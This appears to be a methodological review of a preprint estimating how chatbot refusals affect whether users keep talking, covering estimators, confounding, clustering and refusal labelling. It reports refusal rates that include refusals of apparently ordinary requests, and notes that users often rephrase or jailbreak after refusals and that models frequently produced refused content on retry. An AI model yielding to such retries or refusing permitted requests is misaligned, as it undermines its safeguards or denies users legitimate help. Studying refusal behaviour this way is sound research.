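Nine cells come from LMSYS, three from a general sample of WildChat, and seven from a WildChat sample enriched with risky prompts. The enriched cells contain only conversations whose first message scored above 0.01 for risk, capped at 30,000 to 50,000 per cell. The score doesn't depend on the reply, so these cells are sampled by a risk flag set before the treatment.

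Before estimating, Kireyev also drops every conversation at or below 0.01 from the other twelve cells. Oversampling the risky prompts therefore doesn't bias the ATT he reports, because it adds conversations from above the cut-off without changing their mix, provided the cap removes conversations at random.

The cut-off leaves out some refusals, because models also refuse requests they can't carry out, and those requests need not look risky. Vicuna-13b, an open model, refused in 9.5% of its labelled replies on LMSYS. If that rate also holds for first replies, it refused in about 2,050 of its 21,586 conversations, but only 537 of the refused prompts scored above 0.01. The estimate for Vicuna-13b would then leave out about three-quarters of its refusals. By the same calculation, the estimate for GPT-4o on general WildChat traffic would cover nearly nine-tenths of its refusals.

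### One conversation through the estimator

An appendix traces one conversation from the largest cell, which contains 36,410 conversations with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The user asked for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused, and the user sent nothing more. The same prompt appears ten times in the cell; the model refused it nine times and answered it once.

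The model refused 16.32% of all conversations in the cell. Each conversation contributes one number to the ATT:

- refused: (Y − m₀(X)) / 0.1632
- answered: −odds(X) × (Y − m₀(X)) / 0.1632

Here m₀(X) is the predicted chance that the user continues after an answer. The average of these numbers is the earlier AIPW estimate for the treated.

For the refused conversation, m₀ is 0.293 and Y is 0, so the contribution is −0.293 / 0.1632, or −1.796 using unrounded inputs. The outcome model predicted a 29% chance of another message if the deployed model had answered, and the calculation attributes the shortfall to the refusal.

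In the conversation that the model answered, the user didn't continue either. The prediction was 0.371 and the fitted propensity was 0.497, which gives a contribution of +2.244. The contribution is positive because the user left despite getting an answer, which suggests that the outcome model predicts too many people will continue after an answer and so overstates the loss from refusing. Averaging all 36,410 contributions gives −13.4 percentage points.

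(The main text of the preprint prints a different formula, which has the form used for an ATE. An analyst who copied it would estimate the average effect over all risky prompts, including the five-sixths that the model answered. The appendix's formula matches the stated aim, and Kireyev reports that rerunning the code behind the example reproduces the published estimate.)

The fitted propensities in this example look low. They are 0.559 for the refused conversation and 0.497 for the answered one, but the model refused this prompt nine times out of ten, which gives a 95% interval for the true rate of about 55% to almost 100%. The two values differ because the study fits its models on different subsets of the data, so that no conversation is used to fit the model that predicts it. With a propensity of 0.9, the answered conversation would have contributed +20.5 instead of +2.244. If the propensities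 are often this far off, the estimate depends heavily on the outcome model being right.

### What a refusal costs

Thirteen cells meet the study's precision requirements, which include at least 500 refusals and a 95% interval no wider than 12 points. Seven show significant losses, ranging from 2.9 to 17.4 points. The third column below is an approximation calculated from the preprint's analysis of labelling errors.

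| Model | Pool | Would continue if answered | Effect of refusal, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Enriched | 34% | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Enriched | 28% | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | 30% | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | Enriched | 31% | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | General | 18% | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
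| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | 30% | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Enriched | 14% | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | 11% | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | Enriched | 10% | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | General | 3% | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Enriched | 1–2% | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no chat training) | LMSYS | 7–8% | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Enriched | 25% | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

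In the seven significant cells, a refusal reduces the chance that the user sends another message by 24% to 51%. Some of the null results are weak evidence that refusals have no effect. Only 1–2% of GPT-4.1-mini's users would have continued after an answer, so a refusal could not have lowered that rate by more than about two percentage points.

Adjusting for the prompt changes the estimate substantially in some cells. Koala-13b's users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted difference is only about 3 points. People who send risky prompts to this model tend to leave early whatever it replies, so the raw gap includes departures that the refusal didn't cause. For GPT-4o-mini on the enriched pool, the adjustment reverses the sign of the estimate, from +2 points to −4.9.

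Kireyev notes that the loss shrinks over the three GPT-4 releases, from 17.4 to 9.8 points, but the data don't establish a trend. The difference of 7.6 points has a standard error of about 6, and the three versions served different users in different months.

Llama-2-13b-chat had the highest refusal rate in the study and is among the models whose loss can't be estimated precisely. It refused 68% of its risky prompts, and its fitted propensity was above 0.9 for nearly half of them. At 0.9, each answered conversation has to stand in for nine refused ones. The estimated loss is 24.5 points, but the interval is 23 points wide, about twice the limit. Dropping conversations with propensities below 0.1 or above 0.9 changes the estimate to 18.0. The logs of a company's strictest model may therefore be the least useful for estimating the effect of its refusals.

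### Two estimates for GPT-4o

With the same version of GPT-4o, continuation falls by 7.6 points per refusal in the general sample and 2.9 in the enriched one. Kireyev concludes that the size of the drop depends partly on the users and what they ask, so companies should measure it on their own traffic.

That is plausible, but oversampling can't be the whole explanation. Both cells contain only prompts that scored above 0.01, and random samples of the same risky traffic would give the same ATT except for chance, so the cells must differ in some other way. Their median risk scores are 0.18 and 0.14, and the enriched sample covers an extra month, ending in November 2024. When the model answers, 18% of users in the general sample would continue, compared with 10% in the enriched one. The losses are closer in relative terms, at 42% and 29%.

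Chance could also explain the gap of 4.7 points, which has a 95% interval from −0.5 to +9.9 if the two estimates are independent. To test whether the risk mix explains it, an analyst could reweight the refused conversations in one sample to match the risk scores in the other and see whether the gap closes.

### Many conversations from the same users

The 36,410 conversations in the largest cell come from 4,483 users. One person's conversations tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number from different people. To account for this, Kireyev groups the WildChat conversations by the user's scrambled IP address and computes standard errors that treat each group as one unit.

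The correction is largest for GPT-3.5-turbo. If its conversations were independent, the interval would run from +6.0 to +10.3, and refusals would appear to encourage users to continue. Clustering by user makes the standard error 6.55 times as large, and the interval then includes zero. The cell's 29,936 conversations are therefore about as informative as 700 independent ones. That is far fewer than its 10,130 users, which suggests a few heavy users dominate the estimate.

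The study applied its 12-point limit before clustering. If it had applied the limit to the clustered intervals, four of the thirteen cells would have exceeded it, including the two with the largest losses. Of the nine remaining cells, five would have had a significant loss, and the largest loss would have been 11.9 points instead of 17.4.

LMSYS doesn't identify its users, so for those cells Kireyev can only group near-identical prompts, and the intervals may still be too narrow. A randomised experiment can avoid this problem by using one session per user. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) did this when comparing user behaviour in a test of a retrained chat model, with about 6,700 users assigned to each version.

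### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

No check on the observed covariates can rule out a confounder that the embedding misses. Rosenbaum bounds, named after the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, measure how strong such a confounder would have to be to overturn a result. The analyst matches each refused conversation to an answered one with similar covariates. In the model that *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out, the odds of treatment for the two members of a pair may differ by at most a factor Γ (gamma). The chance that a particular member was the treated one then lies between

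1 / (1 + Γ) and Γ / (1 + Γ)

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding and the chance is 50%. If Γ is 3, the chance can be from 25% to 75%. The analyst repeats the significance test with the least favourable chance in this range, and raises Γ until the result is no longer significant.

Suppose that in 100 matched pairs exactly one of the two users continued, and that in 70 of these it was the user who got an answer. Without hidden confounding, a split at least this favourable to answering would occur by chance about once in 25,000 times. If a hidden factor changed the odds of refusal by 60% (Γ = 1.6), such a split could occur 5% of the time, so the result remains significant at the 5% level for hidden factors up to about that size.

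For comparison, *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020), a study of Chilean pupils who repeated a school year, reports a limit of 34%. Kireyev considers a Γ of 3 or more strong, and six of the thirteen cells meet that threshold.

Three of those six bounds are less reassuring than they look, because they come from pairs matched on the risk score alone. In the Vicuna-13b cell, such matching pairs a request for code "to destroy world" with a medical exam question about a facial nerve. GPT-4o-mini's general cell has a Γ of 4.94 for a matched estimate of −13.1 points, but also accounting for prompt content shrinks the estimate to −1.0, which is not significant. Koala-13b's estimate likewise shrinks from −16.0 to −3.1, and Vicuna-33b's from −32.8 to −11.9. In these cells, content was a strong enough confounder to produce most of the matched estimate, despite the high Γ.

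The other three bounds, between 3.2 and 6.3, come from pairs with similar content as well as similar scores. They support the losses for GPT-4o on general traffic and for the first two GPT-4 releases. But the test treats pairs as independent, so repeated users may inflate these bounds too.

A Γ of 3 is also a weaker safeguard for language models than for people. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) explains that Γ limits the worst bias in any pair, not the average. Two wordings of a request could have nearly the same embedding, yet a model might refuse one 20% of the time and the other 70% of the time, so the odds of refusal would differ by a factor of more than nine. The average bias over all pairs could still be small, but the bounds can't show that.

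### What counts as a refusal

The study uses GPT-5.4-mini to label refusals, with an open model called WildGuard as a fallback. The two agree on 89% of first replies. This is weaker agreement than it seems, because if a model refuses 10% of prompts, a judge that never reported a refusal would agree with a perfect judge 90% of the time.

Repeating the analysis with WildGuard's labels alone is more informative. The losses for the three GPT-4 releases shrink from 17.4 to 13.8 points, from 13.4 to 11.8, and from 9.8 to 6.8, and GPT-4o still shows a loss in both pools. Smaller effects are less stable. Vicuna-13b's loss drops from 7.1 points to 1.8 and is no longer significant. Llama-13b, which had no chat training, goes from a gain of 0.3 points to a significant loss of 2.4, which weakens the preprint's suggestion that the loss arises only in models trained to be safe. For GPT-4o-mini on general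 traffic, WildGuard classifies 82% of the supposed refusals as compliance.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports much lower refusal rates in the same two collections, with refusals making up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS, compared with 6–22% in Kireyev's unenriched cells, and under 1% in WildChat, compared with 2–6%. The samples and the mix of models differ, and the definition of a refusal may differ too.

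Refusals also vary in wording. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the penalty was 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones. Survey participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reacted worst to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance, where the model helps with part of the request. The ATT averages over the kinds of refusal the model wrote, so a company might be able to reduce the penalty by changing how its model refuses, without refusing less.

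### What another message means

A user who continues after a refusal is often still pursuing the same request. Among the non-empty messages that followed refusals, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to get around the refusal, for example with a jailbreak. After an answer, only 6.5% used such tactics. In the GPT-3.5-turbo cell, 41% of the messages after refusals were empty. An empty message makes the model try again, and in a spot check the model often then produced what it had refused. This persistence probably explains the cell's positive estimate, which shrinks to +1.9 when the conversations in each matched pair must come from different users.

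A user who doesn't continue a conversation may not have left. Someone who pastes the same prompt into a new conversation counts as lost in the first one. In the three largest enriched cells, 77–84% of the pairs matched on content came from the same user, so users did resubmit prompts. The outcome also counts a novelist who gives up in frustration the same as a would-be attacker who gives up on a dangerous request, although the refusal was meant to stop the attacker.

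More conversation isn't always good for the user. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, though this is a correlation that doesn't adjust for differences between users. The length of a visit also doesn't predict whether people return. In the experiment with 6,700 users per version, the retrained model raised the share of users who returned after seven days by 2.6 points but didn't change active minutes.

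Reactions to a refusal can also change over time. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) surveyed 53 chatbot users and mental health professionals, who rated the long-term psychological impact of refusals more favourably than the short-term impact (4.07 versus 3.49 on average). Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves when seeking support.

*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of a feature of a conversation from the effect of deploying one system rather than another. The ATT here is the first kind, since it measures the effect of one refusal. A stricter policy would produce many refusals, and users might then change what they ask or switch to another service. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) use users' choices between pairs of models to estimate that strict moderation by proprietary models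 helps weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts.

A sudden policy change can provoke a much stronger reaction than a single refusal. After the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, the share of negative posts in its Reddit forum rose from 13% to 38%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026). People who post there are probably more attached to the app than most users.

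### Asking the model again

Kireyev describes his method as the only causal option when a company can't run an experiment. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, also use the randomness of language models as a source of natural experiments, but they measure the probability of treatment directly instead of predicting it from covariates. For each logged prompt, the analyst has the same model write several more replies, which no user sees, and counts how many have the feature of interest. For the *Encanto* prompt, the analyst could generate 100 replies and use the share that are refusals in place of the fitted 0.559.

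Resampling removes the need for the embedding to capture everything the model reacts to, which is the most doubtful assumption in the refusal study. It requires the company to have saved the full prompt and to still have access to the same model with the same settings. If the model has been withdrawn, adjusting for covariates may be the only option. Resampling also can't restore overlap for prompts that the model always refuses.

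Such prompts may be common in current systems. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran 7,664 test prompts through Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and found that half of the refusals came from a separate input classifier, before the model saw the prompt. If that classifier always gives the same prompt the same score, its refusals don't vary randomly, and estimating their effect would require a holdout or a comparison of prompts just above and below its threshold.

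The newest model in Kireyev's data is GPT-4.1-mini, from April 2025. All the conversations are in English and come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers. He advises against applying his figures to consumer products and has released the labels and code so that companies can repeat the analysis on their own logs.
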